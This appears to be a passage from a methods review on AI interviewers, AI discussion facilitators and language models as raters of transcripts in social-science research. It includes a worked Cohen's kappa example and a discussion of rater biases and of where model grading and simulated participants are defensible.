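In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel tested an AI interviewer called Anna with a recruitment company in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna said at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test.

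Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.7 percent received an offer, compared with 8.7 percent of those interviewed by a person. Those the AI interviewed were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. The AI covered more topics on average. Applicants found it less natural but were about equally willing to recommend the company, and fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3 percent compared with 6.0).

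The extra offers could partly reflect recruiters judging the two kinds of interview differently, because they scored either their own interviews or the AI's and gave the AI's higher scores. But among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6 percent more likely to be employed after a month, so the recruiters do not seem to have let in weaker applicants. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

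AI interviewers appeal to researchers mainly because they can conduct many interviews. Park and colleagues' interviewer completed more than 2,000 hours of conversation, and in pilot tests its transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers as those of trained human interviewers. But an AI interviewer can change who takes part. In the job experiment, 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent of interviews had technical problems. A study of attitudes to chatbots would lose the people who dislike them most. When applicants could choose, 78 percent picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores.

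### Leading a group discussion

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a model learn from recorded discussions when a facilitator should speak and what to say. Groups of three people discussed a policy, negotiated over a sum of money and tried to agree on a charity. In the first stage, 144 groups did so with an AI facilitator that followed instructions the researchers had written for each task.

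A model then read the transcripts and the participants' feedback, and wrote a set of general rules. At selected points in the discussions, a second model compared what the facilitator would say under the new rules and under the previous ones. This process kept rules that helped and removed those that repeatedly did harm, leaving a final set of 53.

In the second stage, 154 new groups used the facilitator with these rules. They felt more comfortable speaking than the earlier groups, reported less friction and anger, and felt about as productive. The facilitator also spoke 25 percent less often. The ratings are promising for research on frustration because they came from the participants themselves. But the two stages took place at different times, without random assignment between them, so differences between the groups could explain some of the improvement. Every group had an AI facilitator,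 so we can't tell whether people would have been happier without one.

### How models score conversations

Researchers were scoring text by machine before ChatGPT existed. Chen (2024) had 120 people in Taiwan talk to characters based on GPT-3, then scored the conversations with two specialised programs. One estimated the probability that each reply was relevant to the previous message. The other scored the text for 11 emotions, such as joy and anger. Together, these scores helped predict how people rated the experience. Chen translated the messages into English before scoring them, which may have lost some of their emotion.

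Researchers can now ask a language model to rate a transcript for quality, frustration or human-likeness, using a prompt that explains what each score means. They check the ratings by having people score a sample of the same transcripts.

The percentage of matching scores is a poor check. Suppose people mark 20 of 100 messages as frustrated. A model that never marks any message as frustrated agrees with them on 80, but is useless. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

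κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the useless model, chance agreement is also 80 percent, so kappa is 0. If another model marks 20 messages as frustrated and people agree with it on 10 of them, the model and the people still match on 80 messages. Chance agreement is now 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.38. The model that judged Liu and colleagues' facilitator reached a kappa of 0.70.

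Model raters can be biased even when their kappa is respectable. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) lists research in which models favoured longer answers, or answers in a particular position, and applied the same scale inconsistently. Showing each pair of answers in both orders helps reduce position bias. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people who had just argued with the agent found it robotic, while GPT-5.1 rated its human-likeness higher than they did by more than half the scale. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

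A model may also prefer text written by itself or by a closely related model. In a comparison of two chatbots, this would favour one of them, and scoring more conversations would only make the wrong result look more certain. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers altered a simulated user so that it gave one agent kinder feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four sets of tests they tried detected the favouritism.

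Liu and colleagues used Google Gemini models as both judge and facilitator. Any bias towards Gemini is less of a concern here because the judge compared two versions of the same facilitator and people later rated the result. When researchers compare chatbots from different companies, they can use rater models from several companies and check the gap between model and human scores separately for each chatbot. A single kappa for all the conversations could hide a bias towards one chatbot.

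### Which uses are defensible

A model can reasonably grade work in a productivity experiment if the task has a clear standard and people check a sample, as Cruces and colleagues did with their business problems. Using a model makes it affordable to grade thousands of answers, and fatigue doesn't affect its grading. Model grading is hardest to justify when the same model helped write the answers, since the workers who relied on it most could get the highest marks.

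Researchers can't measure productivity with simulated workers, because a simulated clerk doesn't spend 20 minutes on a letter or get bored checking the tenth draft. Simulated workers can still be useful before an experiment. If a simulated clerk misreads the instructions, a real one may too, and finding out before paying participants is cheaper.

Simulated participants are probably least suited to studying frustration, because they are patient, polite and quick to try something else. They can still help find dead ends. If even a simulated customer can't cancel an insurance policy, the chatbot probably has a fault worth fixing. But a simulated customer's success is much weaker evidence of whether a real customer would give up. Models are more useful for selecting real conversations for people to check.

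In studies of anthropomorphism, Ibrahim and colleagues found that models can count human-like cues fairly well. Asking a model how human a chatbot seems is harder to defend, because the question is about the chatbot's effect on a person, and GPT-5.1's answers were far from people's. An AI interviewer is also a poor choice for this topic unless researchers compare it with a human interviewer or a written questionnaire. Its own voice and manner may change how someone who has just talked to it for half an hour answers when it asks whether machines have feelings.
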